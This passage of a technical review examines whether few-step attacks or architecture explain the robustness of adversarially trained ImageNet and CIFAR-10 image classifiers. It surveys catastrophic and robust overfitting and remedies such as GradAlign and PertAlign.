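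The difference would matter because a weak reference attack makes few-step attacks look stronger than they are. Suppose that PGD-1 reaches a loss of 2.0, PGD-200 gets stuck at 2.1, and the true maximum is 3.0. The measured *d*₁ is −0.05, but it would be −0.33 relative to the true maximum. PGD could plausibly get stuck like this on a vision transformer. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Jain and Dutta, 2024) traces a form of gradient masking to numerical underflow in the attention layers. ConvNeXt has no attention layers, so this underflow cannot explain its results.

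### Few-step attacks on three architectures

Debenedetti and colleagues measured *d*ₖ for PGD-1, PGD-2, PGD-5 and PGD-10 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared the GELU version of ResNet-50 with XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T, both of which they trained with their own recipe. They repeated the measurements every ten epochs over 100 epochs of training and computed confidence intervals from three runs.

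The number of attack steps in training was the same for all three. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, list one step for each of them. The value of *d*₁ therefore describes roughly the kind of attack that each model trained against, and no model had the advantage of a longer one. (The larger XCiT-L12, which ended up training with two steps, was not part of the comparison.)

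One-step attacks came closer to the reference on XCiT-S12 than on ResNet-50 throughout training, and attacks with 2, 5 and 10 steps showed a similar pattern. Few-step attacks were also highly effective on ConvNeXt-T. Debenedetti and colleagues published these results as curves without exact values. They concluded that how easy the inner maximization is strongly influences how well adversarial training works.

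A model's loss surface changes as it learns, so a single measurement at the end of training would have been less informative. Szymkowiak and colleagues followed a ConvNeXt-T through training without adversarial examples and measured how far its linear prediction held. The range stayed above 13 gray levels for the first third of an epoch, then fell to 1.4 by the end of the first epoch and 0.17 by the end of training. Because the range shrinks, an attack that needs only one step early in training may need several later.

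Robust accuracies that the two groups published separately fit the same pattern. If few-step attacks are nearly as strong as long ones, a model's accuracy should hardly fall as PGD takes more steps:

| Model | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Fall from 5 to 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, light recipe | 49.16% | 48.91% | 48.69% | 0.47 points | 41.78% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 44.01% | 40.98% | 40.27% | 3.74 points | 35.51% |
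| DeiT-S | 43.95% | 41.03% | 40.32% | 3.63 points | 35.50% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 38.70% | 34.19% | 32.26% | 6.44 points | 26.41% |

The first row comes from Debenedetti and colleagues and the others from Bai and colleagues. Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, with heavy augmentation phased in over the first epochs. DeiT-S has the same robust accuracy as the GELU ResNet-50 and almost the same fall, so attention alone does not make short attacks effective.

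The two groups are only roughly comparable. Debenedetti and colleagues label their PGD runs as 8/255, but the accuracies only make sense for 4/255. The groups may also have used different step sizes. Most of the drop in the last three rows happens between 5 and 10 steps, which would happen if the steps were slightly too small for a five-step attack. But the models' losses follow the same order between 10 and 100 steps, where step size should matter less. XCiT-S12 loses 0.22 points, the GELU ResNet-50 and DeiT-S lose 0.71 each, and the ReLU ResNet-50 loses 1.93.

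XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T have quite different designs, but they share a training recipe that ResNet-50 did not use. The comparison therefore does not show whether the design or the recipe made few-step attacks more effective. Training a ResNet-50 with the same recipe would help, but it may be difficult. The recipe uses the AdamW optimizer, and Bai and colleagues found that adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed when they switched to AdamW.

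### One architecture under two recipes

A second comparison avoids this problem by keeping the architecture fixed. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 with both the usual transformer recipe and their own lighter one.

The usual recipe combines a weight decay of 0.05 with four heavy augmentations. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image onto another and mixes the labels accordingly, RandAugment applies random distortions such as rotations, and Random Erasing covers part of the image. The light recipe keeps only random crops, horizontal flips and small colour changes, raises the weight decay to 0.5 and phases in the perturbation budget.

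Debenedetti and colleagues found these settings by training 32 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, mostly with XCiT-N12, which has only 3 million parameters. They tried all 16 combinations of the four augmentations and measured robust accuracy with APGD-CE. Robust accuracy was 39.22% with no augmentations and 35.38% with all four. Random Erasing alone made no difference and MixUp alone lowered accuracy by less than a point, but CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing together lowered it to 32.40%.

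They then added the changes one at a time to XCiT-S12 on the full ImageNet:

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | – |
| + gradual increase of ε | 71.98% | 29.36% | +0.66 points |
| + lighter augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% | +9.42 points |
| + higher weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% | +3.00 points |

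The size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes. On the 100-class subset, gradually increasing ε over 20 epochs raised robust accuracy by 4.40 points, much more than on the full dataset. Still, lighter augmentation accounts for most of the improvement on the full dataset. In ordinary training, the usual recipe works better than the light one, giving XCiT-S12 a clean accuracy of 80.53% compared with 78.96%.

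To measure *d*ₖ, Debenedetti and colleagues compared the finished light recipe with the version in the second row, which increased ε gradually but was otherwise trained in the usual way. Few-step attacks were far less effective on the model with the usual recipe, and less effective even than on ResNet-50. The two XCiT models have the same architecture and number of attack steps, but their robust accuracy differs by 12.42 points. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for the attack-strength explanation. It also shows that the way the learner updates the weights can greatly change how effective attacks are on a given architecture.

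However, the recipe also changes augmentation and weight decay, both forms of regularization, which is meant to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. When Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the recipe, they explained its success by suggesting that heavy augmentation makes the task too hard, since adversarial perturbations already regularize the model. They also argued that heavily augmented images use up the network's capacity without improving generalization enough to make up for it, and they cited earlier work in which a larger weight decay narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones. These effects on the learner could produce a more robust model even if the strength of the attack didn't change.

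Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S kept only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5 when they used heavy augmentation from the start. They similarly attributed this to training examples that were too hard to learn from. When they phased the augmentation in over ten epochs, accuracy rose to about 44%. Their explanation is in tension with the idea that the usual recipe fails because its training examples are too easy, though both can be true. Heavy distortion can make an image hard to recognize even when the perturbation added to it is far from the worst possible one. If both are true, it is unclear which problem the light recipe solved.

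Measuring the model in the third row, with light augmentation but the old weight decay, would have narrowed this down. If few-step attacks were already effective on it, the last three points of robustness probably had another cause. Other architectures offer another test, because the recipe helped them by different amounts. Debenedetti and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of DeiT-S from 32.70% to 37.90%, but that of PoolFormer-M12, which replaces attention with simple averaging, only from 34.08% to 34.72%. PoolFormer kept the lower weight decay because training was unstable with the higher one. If the recipe works by strengthening the attack, *d*₁ should have moved much more for DeiT-S than for PoolFormer, but they did not report it for either model.

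### From correlation to cause

The measurements cover four combinations of architecture and recipe. Few-step attacks were most effective on the two most robust models, XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T with the light recipe. They were less effective on ResNet-50 and least effective on XCiT-S12 with the usual recipe, which was also the least robust model. If attack effectiveness were unrelated to robustness, the two rankings would still match this closely about one time in twelve. The four models are also not independent, since two share an architecture and three share at least part of the light recipe.

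Robustness could also make attacks more effective, rather than the other way around. In the 2017 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training itself made FGSM a better substitute for PGD. The curves over 100 epochs are weak evidence against this explanation, because XCiT-S12 had its advantage throughout training, which would be surprising if attacks became effective only once a model was already robust. But robustness also develops during training, so deciding which came first would require measuring robust accuracy under a strong attack at each of the same epochs.

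Debenedetti and colleagues considered a simpler objection, that a model might be easy to attack only because it is badly trained. This can happen. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, so that they could only memorize the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet the linear prediction held over a range 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as in the same networks trained on the true labels. One would expect a single gradient step to work well on such a network, but that would not be evidence that the model is good.

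Debenedetti and colleagues replied that bad training cannot be the reason why few-step attacks work on their XCiT-S12, because it is also more accurate on unaltered images than the XCiT-S12 trained with the usual recipe. The margin is small, at 72.34% to 71.98%, and could be chance with 5,000 test images. Even so, equal accuracy on unaltered images is enough to show that the model was not badly trained. The reply does not answer the more serious objection that good training may produce both effective few-step attacks and robustness.

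Local linearity is the most likely common cause of the two, and researchers can change it directly. *SORA* (2026) describes one method, Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement (ELLE), which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. ELLE picks two random points *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ within the budget around an image, and a third point *x*꜀ on the line between them, at a fraction α of the way from *x*ᵦ to *x*ₐ. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

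$$E_{\text{lin}} = \big|L(x_c) - \alpha L(x_a) - (1-\alpha) L(x_b)\big|^2$$

If the loss is linear between the two endpoints, the loss at the third point is the weighted average of theirs, and the penalty is zero. If the endpoints have losses of 1.0 and 2.0 and the midpoint has a loss of 1.8 instead of 1.5, the penalty is 0.09. Computing the penalty takes three forward passes and no further attack steps.

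ELLE reduces catastrophic overfitting, even with large perturbation budgets and long training. It makes the loss more linear without changing the number of attack steps, but a more linear loss also makes the one-step attack more effective. A model trained with ELLE could therefore be more robust because of the linearity itself or because of the stronger attack. Telling these explanations apart requires models whose losses are equally linear but whose training attacks differ in strength.

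The linear ranges that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured cannot replace such a test, because they describe embeddings rather than the loss. They were also nearly the same for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, even though few-step attacks were more effective on ConvNeXt-T.

### Limits of the measure

*d*ₖ is relative to each model's own reference loss, so the same absolute shortfall can look large or small. A one-step attack that falls 0.2 short gives −0.10 if the reference loss is 2.0 and −0.05 if it is 4.0. Less robust models tend to have higher reference losses, which should make attacks on them look more effective. Debenedetti and colleagues found the opposite, so dividing by the reference loss is unlikely to explain their result.

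A model's confidence also affects *d*ₖ. For example, if a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 after PGD-1 and 0.20 after PGD-200, the losses are 1.20 and 1.61, and *d*₁ is −0.25. Doubling the scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities doesn't change its decisions or, with two classes, the signs of the gradient, so the perturbations stay the same. But the probabilities become 0.155 and 0.059, the losses become 1.86 and 2.83, and *d*₁ falls to −0.34, which wrongly suggests that the attack is weaker.

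This could affect the comparison of recipes, because MixUp and CutMix train a model on blended labels, which tends to make it less confident. In the two-class example, lower confidence moves *d*₁ towards zero. If the same holds with 1,000 classes, attacks on the XCiT-S12 trained with the usual recipe would have looked more effective than they were, and the true difference between the recipes would be larger than the measured one.

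The effect of the choice of images is harder to judge. Debenedetti and colleagues measured *d*ₖ on validation images, but the explanation concerns the examples that the model trained on. Training repeatedly lowered the one-step loss around those examples, so if the model learned to weaken the one-step attack, the effect could be strongest there. The usual recipe also included augmentation, so the attack in training worked on blended and distorted images with blended labels, whereas the measurement used ordinary photographs with a single label each. One step may have come closer to the worst case on the blended images than on the photographs, or fallen further short.

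The experiment needed 160 evaluations, too many for Debenedetti and colleagues' GPU budget, so they ran it on Google's TPU chips. Because of a software bug, they had to leave the models in training mode, in which batch normalization uses the statistics of the current batch and the loss for one image depends partly on the other images in the batch. This complicates comparing the three designs, which depend on batch normalization to different extents. ResNet-50 uses it throughout, XCiT uses it in the small convolutions that connect neighbouring patches, and ConvNeXt does not use it at all. However, they also ran their training attacks in this mode, so the measurements may describe those attacks better than evaluation mode would have. They expected little effect on robustness, but they did not measure *d*ₖ in both modes.

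### Later work on the light recipe

No one appears to have published a repeat of the *d*ₖ comparison. Later work has disputed the recipe instead. Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from networks that were already fully trained on clean ImageNet images, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues had started from random weights. They then compared different levels of augmentation over 50 epochs, with a two-step attack at 4/255:

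| Augmentation | ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | ViT-S with convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Light recipe's augmentation | 45.3% | 43.6% |
| Heavy | 47.5% | 44.0% |

The percentages are robust accuracies under AutoAttack. The convolutional stem is a short stack of convolutions that replaces the step that cuts the image into patches. Heavy augmentation clearly helped ConvNeXt-T. The three ViT-S results are within one percentage point of each other, about the difference chance would produce with 5,000 test images. Singh and colleagues also tried weight decays above and below 0.05, but neither improved robustness.

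The second attack step does not explain why heavy augmentation worked here, since a one-step version of the same ConvNeXt-T, also trained with heavy augmentation, still reached 46.4%. The initial weights are a more likely reason. Singh and colleagues, like Debenedetti and colleagues before them, saw training fail when they combined heavy augmentation with random initial weights.

Heavy augmentation therefore does not always make adversarial training worse, and the problem with XCiT-S12 under the usual recipe probably depended on starting from random weights. The attack-strength explanation is consistent with this if clean pre-training keeps few-step attacks effective despite the augmentation. In that case, *d*₁ should be at least as close to zero for the ConvNeXt-T trained with heavy augmentation as for the one trained with random crops only, which is 5.3 points less robust. Singh and colleagues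 did not measure *d*₁, but they released their code and robust models, so anyone could test this without training new models.

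## Experiments that change the number of attack steps

If harder training examples make models more robust, training the same architecture against a stronger attack should increase its robustness. Researchers can test this by training it several times and changing only the number of attack steps. If more steps did not increase robustness, that would be strong evidence against the attack-strength explanation. An increase would still not explain why XCiT-S12 is more robust than ResNet-50.

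### From one step to sixteen

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a wide ResNet with 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of steps in the training attack from one to sixteen, keeping the budget at 8/255. They ran the series with and without 500,000 additional photographs labeled by another classifier. To measure robust accuracy, they combined two attacks from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, another strong attack.

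| Attack steps | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Robust accuracy rises with every increase in the number of steps, but the gains shrink. Without the extra images, going from 4 to 8 steps adds 2.14 points according to Gowal and colleagues' table, though their text says 2.59. Going from 8 to 10 adds 0.75 points, and going from 10 to 16 adds 0.51. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the ten-step training ten times, the results had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The gain from 10 to 16 steps is not much larger than this variation, but it is probably real because the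 series with extra images shows nearly the same gain.

Going from 2 to 4 attack steps added just 0.16 points without the extra images, which looks odd. The step sizes may explain this. Up to four steps, Gowal and colleagues made each step shorter as they added more, so the attack could always move each pixel by 10/255 in total. From eight steps on, they held the step size at about 1.8/255, so the total distance grew. Their attack began at a random point, so a pixel that started at −6/255 had to move 14/255 to reach the opposite edge of the budget. Four steps of 2.5/255 could not cover that distance, but eight steps of 1.8/255 just could. Part of the gain from 4 to 8 steps may therefore come from the greater distance the attack could move each pixel.

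The one-step result needs a different explanation. The one-step model's clean accuracy is about 15 points below that of every other model in the first series, although weaker attacks usually leave clean accuracy higher. During training, Gowal and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best robust accuracy on a separate set of images. The one-step version they kept has 70% clean accuracy and probably dates from early in training, before the model suffered catastrophic overfitting. If so, much of the 14-point jump from one step to two comes from avoiding catastrophic overfitting, and the jump overstates what a second step adds when one-step training works.

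### One step against seven, two against ten

One-step training can reach much higher accuracy than 33%. Wong, Rice and Kolter (*Fast is better than free*, 2020) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using FGSM from a random start, with a step of 10/255 and a budget of 8/255. The model was 46.06% accurate under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Training took only 12 minutes on one graphics card.

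Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. They compared it with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues reported for training with PGD-7, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test attack. When Wong and colleagues trained their own network with PGD-7, it reached 50.69%, 4.6 points more than with one step, though it also trained for 40 epochs instead of 30. Their results therefore show that a single step can provide most, but not all, of the robustness that seven steps provide.

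In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) compared training with one, two and ten attack steps on the same type of network. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They trained every model five times and tested it with 50-step PGD.

| Training attack | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 at 16/255 | SVHN at 8/255 | SVHN at 12/255 |
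|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

At 8/255, increasing the number of attack steps from two to ten added 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 points on SVHN. At the larger budgets, two steps were not reliably enough. The average was 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, because only some of the five runs collapsed. At small budgets, the number of steps hardly mattered. All the training attacks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared, including plain FGSM, gave nearly the same robustness up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN.

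They also found that a badly chosen step size can reduce robust accuracy more than using too few steps. With a random start, two steps of 4/255 gave 45.06% on CIFAR-10, while two steps of 8/255 gave 48.07%. This three-point difference is larger than the gain from increasing the number of steps from two to ten.

Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared training with one attack step and with seven on ResNet-50, but they limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Across many test budgets, the one-step models were more accurate under small perturbations but less accurate under large ones, so a comparison at one budget can miss part of the effect of the extra steps. Training with a smaller budget would produce much the same pattern, which suggests that the single step often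 did not find the worst-case perturbation.

On easy problems, extra attack steps add little robustness. Wong and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3 of the brightness range. Robust accuracy was 88.77% after training with one step and 89.90% after training with 40. For a smaller budget of 0.1, they used a verification method that determines for each image whether any adversarial example exists. The two models scored 96.8% and 96.7%, so the near tie at that budget is not due to a test attack that missed adversarial examples.

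### XCiT-L12 with one step and with two

The clearest result on ImageNet comes from XCiT-L12, which was less robust than its size suggested. When Debenedetti and colleagues scaled up XCiT with their light recipe and one attack step, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.78% for XCiT-S12 to 45.24% for XCiT-M12. It then fell to 43.78% for XCiT-L12, even though that model has 104 million parameters, more than twice as many as XCiT-M12.

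| Model | Attack steps in training | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-M12 | 1 | 51.50% | 47.58% | 45.24% |
| XCiT-L12 | 1 | 52.22% | 46.14% | 43.78% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2 | – | – | 47.60% |

When trained with one attack step, XCiT-L12 was slightly more accurate than XCiT-M12 under PGD-10 but less accurate under the stronger APGD-CE. Switching from PGD-10 to APGD-CE lowered the accuracy of XCiT-M12 by 3.9 points and that of XCiT-L12 by 6.1, so PGD-10 missed more adversarial examples for XCiT-L12. This is a warning sign of mild gradient masking, which would be expected if the larger network had partly learned to weaken its one-step training attack.

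Debenedetti and colleagues may have made the problem worse by how they chose which version of the model to keep. In the smaller experiments they used to develop the recipe, they kept the version of each model with the highest accuracy under FGSM. If they chose XCiT-L12 the same way, this would have favoured versions on which FGSM worked badly.

Debenedetti and colleagues then trained XCiT-L12 with two attack steps, and its robust accuracy rose by 3.8 points to 47.60%. A gain of that size on 5,000 test images is unlikely to be due to chance, although they do not report repeated runs. Changing only the attack moved the largest model from behind XCiT-M12 to ahead of it. They did not train XCiT-M12 with two steps, and doing so could shrink the lead. They also did not report PGD-10 and APGD-CE results for the two-step model, which would have shown whether the masking had gone.

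A second attack step seems to help some other models less. It added only 1.1 points to the robust accuracy of the ConvNeXt-T that Singh and colleagues trained with heavy augmentation. The attack-strength explanation predicts such differences, because a second step should add little when the first already produces a perturbation close to the worst case. But the ConvNeXt-T was much smaller than XCiT-L12 and had started from fully trained weights, so the architecture is only one possible reason for the difference.

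### How one-step training collapses

In catastrophic overfitting, the training attack loses almost all its strength while the architecture, the data and the number of steps stay the same. Wong and colleagues gave the phenomenon its name. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed it in an 18-layer ResNet that they trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, the following changes took place within a single epoch:

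| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measure of local linearity. It compares the direction of the gradient at a clean image with its direction at a random point η within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

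A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way everywhere, so FGSM finds the worst case. A value near 0 means the gradient at the clean image is almost useless for predicting the loss nearby.

Training starts well because randomly initialized networks have fairly linear loss surfaces. The ResNet began with a gradient alignment of 0.85. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, which corresponds to a *d*₁ of about −0.05 with PGD as the reference attack. The FGSM examples were thus nearly as hard as the PGD ones, and the model became more robust by training on them.

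But the learner lowers the loss only at the point FGSM reaches, and it can do so by bending the loss surface, as raising *c* did in the two-pixel example. Once FGSM produces harmless perturbations, nothing in the training loss discourages further bending. The loss under FGSM keeps falling, which looks like progress, even though PGD finds an adversarial example for every image.

The perturbations that still fool a collapsed model are often smaller than those it trained on. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed model with PGD, many pixels changed by less than the full budget, whereas on a robust model most changes were close to the full budget. *SORA* reports a similar result from FGSM steps of different lengths. A collapsed model trained at 8/255 had learned to withstand steps of roughly that size, such as 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2/255 in the same direction.

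Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the bending to a single filter in a much smaller network, with one convolutional layer and four filters. This network collapsed around epoch 6 of training at 10/255. The filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. On clean images its output was mostly negative, so the ReLU after it set most values to zero and the filter contributed little to the gradient. A small amount of random noise pushed nearly half of the values above zero, and the filter then dominated the gradient. Removing it raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the bending in deep networks.

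### Remedies and what they reveal about the cause

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and ended training when accuracy under this attack suddenly fell. For FGSM without a random start, this raised the final robust accuracy from 0.00% to 38.86%. Stopping early also left clean accuracy at 71.14%.

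A random start prevents the collapse in many cases, but researchers disagree about why. Wong and colleagues reached 44.01% with a random start and a step of 8/255, and 46.06% with a step of 10/255. With steps larger than 11/255, the model collapsed again. They suggested that the random start helps by making the changes more varied. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε in one direction or the other, so the model is never trained on smaller changes and learns to resist only the extremes.

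Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training with PGD-10 and then moving every pixel of the perturbation to the nearest edge of the budget. The model again saw only the extremes, yet it reached 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Variety was therefore not necessary. They proposed instead that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. If a pixel starts near the edge and the step would carry it outside the budget, clipping cuts the change short. For a random start and a step of size α, the mean squared change per pixel is

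$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}$$

With a budget of 8/255, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 produces a root-mean-square perturbation of about 7/255 per coordinate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and far more than the 36.35% with a full step of 8/255. The shorter step limits the attack to smaller perturbations, but FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over the shorter distance, so the nominally weaker attack produced a more robust model.

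Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation either. De Jorge and colleagues proposed noise-augmented FGSM in 2022. *SORA* describes it as using larger random noise than FGSM with a random start and omitting the clipping. Adding noise to a full step without clipping makes the average squared change larger than in plain FGSM, yet the method often avoids the collapse. In *SORA*'s comparison on 100 classes of ImageNet at 8/255, plain FGSM ended at 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack and noise-augmented FGSM at 15.52%. On PathMNIST, a dataset of small medical images, noise-augmented FGSM kept only 1.90%, so a method that works on one dataset can fail on another even with the same architecture.

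Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, counters the bending by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. On CIFAR-10, one-step training with GradAlign reached 47.58% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 28.88% at 16/255, where FGSM fell to zero with or without a random start. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. One-step training with GradAlign was still 2.5 points behind PGD-10 at 8/255 and 4.4 points behind at 16/255.

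GradAlign improved robustness only where the collapse was a risk. On CIFAR-10, adding it to PGD-2 raised average robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80% at 16/255, but at 8/255 the average fell from 48.43% to 47.76%. These results suggest that making the loss surface more linear does little to strengthen an attack that is already fairly effective.

*SORA* proposes a cheaper way to notice the problem early. Its measure, PertAlign, compares the gradient at the attack's starting point with the gradient at the point where the attack ends:

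$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)\big)$$

Here *x*′ is the image after the random start. One-step training already computes the first gradient to find the perturbation. The learner's weight update needs a backward pass at the perturbed image, and extending that pass to the pixels gives the second gradient with almost no extra computation. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (1, 0.2) at the clean image and (0.5, −0.3) at FGSM's corner, so PertAlign is 0.74. When the learner raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.6, PertAlign falls to 0.55, even though the training loss improves.

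In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD did not visibly diverge until around batch 3,825. Gradient alignment fell at the same time as PertAlign but takes more computation. Other warning signs, including the ELLE penalty for non-linearity, changed later. In this run the loss surface became more curved before robustness disappeared, so the curvature was not just a consequence of the model having already failed.

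The training method in *SORA* uses the same two gradients to set a maximum step size. The maximum is larger where the loss surface is nearly linear and smaller where it curves, and the method chooses each pixel's step at random up to that maximum. On CIFAR-10, the method almost always allowed the longest step. On PathMNIST, it kept adjusting the maximum and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. These models all had the same architecture and were trained with one attack step, so the number of steps is a poor measure of attack strength.

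### Robustness that declines slowly

Models can also lose robustness gradually during adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. After a certain point, robust accuracy on new images declines as training continues, so the best model comes from before the end of training. Gowal and colleagues saw the same decline with a ten-step attack. Training for 400 epochs instead of 200 lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points, and with the extra images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it by 1.43 points.

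Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, argued that robustness drops after long training because the training perturbations have become too weak, so the model no longer learns from real worst cases. If so, the problem is in the inner maximization, and a stronger attack should prevent the drop. Rice and colleagues instead attributed the drop to the model fitting its training images too closely, in which case a stronger attack on the same images may not help.

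Robust accuracy on the training images helps tell these explanations apart. If the attack has become too weak, a strong attack should succeed on training images as well as new ones, whereas a model that has overfitted should remain robust on the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that catastrophic overfitting leaves a model with low robustness on both, while robust overfitting leaves it more robust on training images than on new ones. Weak perturbations are therefore a convincing explanation for the collapse of one-step training, but less so for the slow decline in Gowal and colleagues' ten-step runs.

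Training with GradAlign also suggests that the two problems are separate. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting even over 200 epochs, but models trained for longer than 30 epochs still became slightly less robust on test images. Robustness therefore depends partly on how well the model generalizes from its adversarial examples, and under the architecture explanation, designs should differ in how well they do this.

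### When a stronger attack does not help

A stronger search for adversarial examples during training can also lead to gradient masking. Gowal and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss in their ten-step training attack with the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. Attackers often use this loss in testing because it can make an attack more effective. The resulting model scored higher than the cross-entropy model under 40-step PGD (54.72% compared with 53.87%) but lower under the stronger combination of attacks (48.79% compared with 50.80%). The weaker test ranked the models in the wrong order, as with the one-step XCiT-L12, even though the training attack here had ten steps.

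Allowing larger perturbations during training is another way to make the examples harder. When Gowal and colleagues raised the limit from 8/255 to 9.6/255 but still tested at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%. They also made this change with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against the stability of the model's predictions. When training included extra images, the robust accuracy of TRADES fell from 59.45% to 58.64%. How much a model benefits from harder examples therefore depends on the rest of the training method.

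Strong attacks also seem to matter less early in training. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the analysis by Wang and colleagues (2019) suggests that the inner maximization needs to be solved accurately mainly towards the end. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed starting with FGSM and switching to PGD later. Debenedetti and colleagues benefited from raising ε gradually, which is consistent with this. If this is right, a difference in *d*₁ during the last epochs should affect the finished model more than an equal difference in the first ones.

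In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the model misclassifies the input instead of continuing towards the highest loss. They argued that this preserves robustness while reducing clean accuracy less. The method calls into question the assumption, in the simplest version of the attack-strength explanation, that the examples closest to the worst case are always the best to train on. It does not show that ineffective attacks are good enough, because the attack still has to find inputs that the model gets wrong.

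A one-step attack can be sufficient if training starts from suitable weights. In 2025, Zhao and Bagchi found that FGSM training is much more stable when fine-tuning already trained networks than when starting from random weights. FGSM fine-tuning did not collapse at perturbation budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, and the models were only slightly less robust than with PGD-7. When they trained only the last layer, FGSM remained stable at even larger budgets. This fits the account of the collapse as a bending of the loss surface, because changing only the last layer can bend the surface in few ways.

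### From one model to several

Attack strength clearly affects how robust a single model becomes. Very weak attacks can leave it with no robustness, and stronger ones raise its robust accuracy by several points before the gains level off. But this would be true even if architecture were the only reason XCiT-S12 is more robust than ResNet-50, so these gains do not show that attack strength explains the difference between the two. Similarly, most models become more accurate when they train for longer, but that does not explain why one design is more accurate than another after equally long training.

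The attack-strength explanation requires that a stronger training attack help ResNet-50 more than it helps XCiT-S12 or ConvNeXt-T. None of these experiments ran the same series of step counts on ResNet-50 and either of the other two models. Most used CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where one-step training is much less stable than on ImageNet at 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with FGSM and saw no catastrophic overfitting at 2/255 or 4/255. A collapse of the training attack is therefore unlikely to explain ResNet-50's lower robustness, though a milder weakness in the attack still could.

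They also added GradAlign to this training at 4/255. Accuracy under PGD was 30.5% with it and 30.6% without it. If a curved loss surface had been limiting the ResNet's robustness by making FGSM ineffective, one would expect some improvement. But they gave the penalty a small weight and did not report how much more effective it made the attack, so the result is only weak evidence against the attack-strength explanation.

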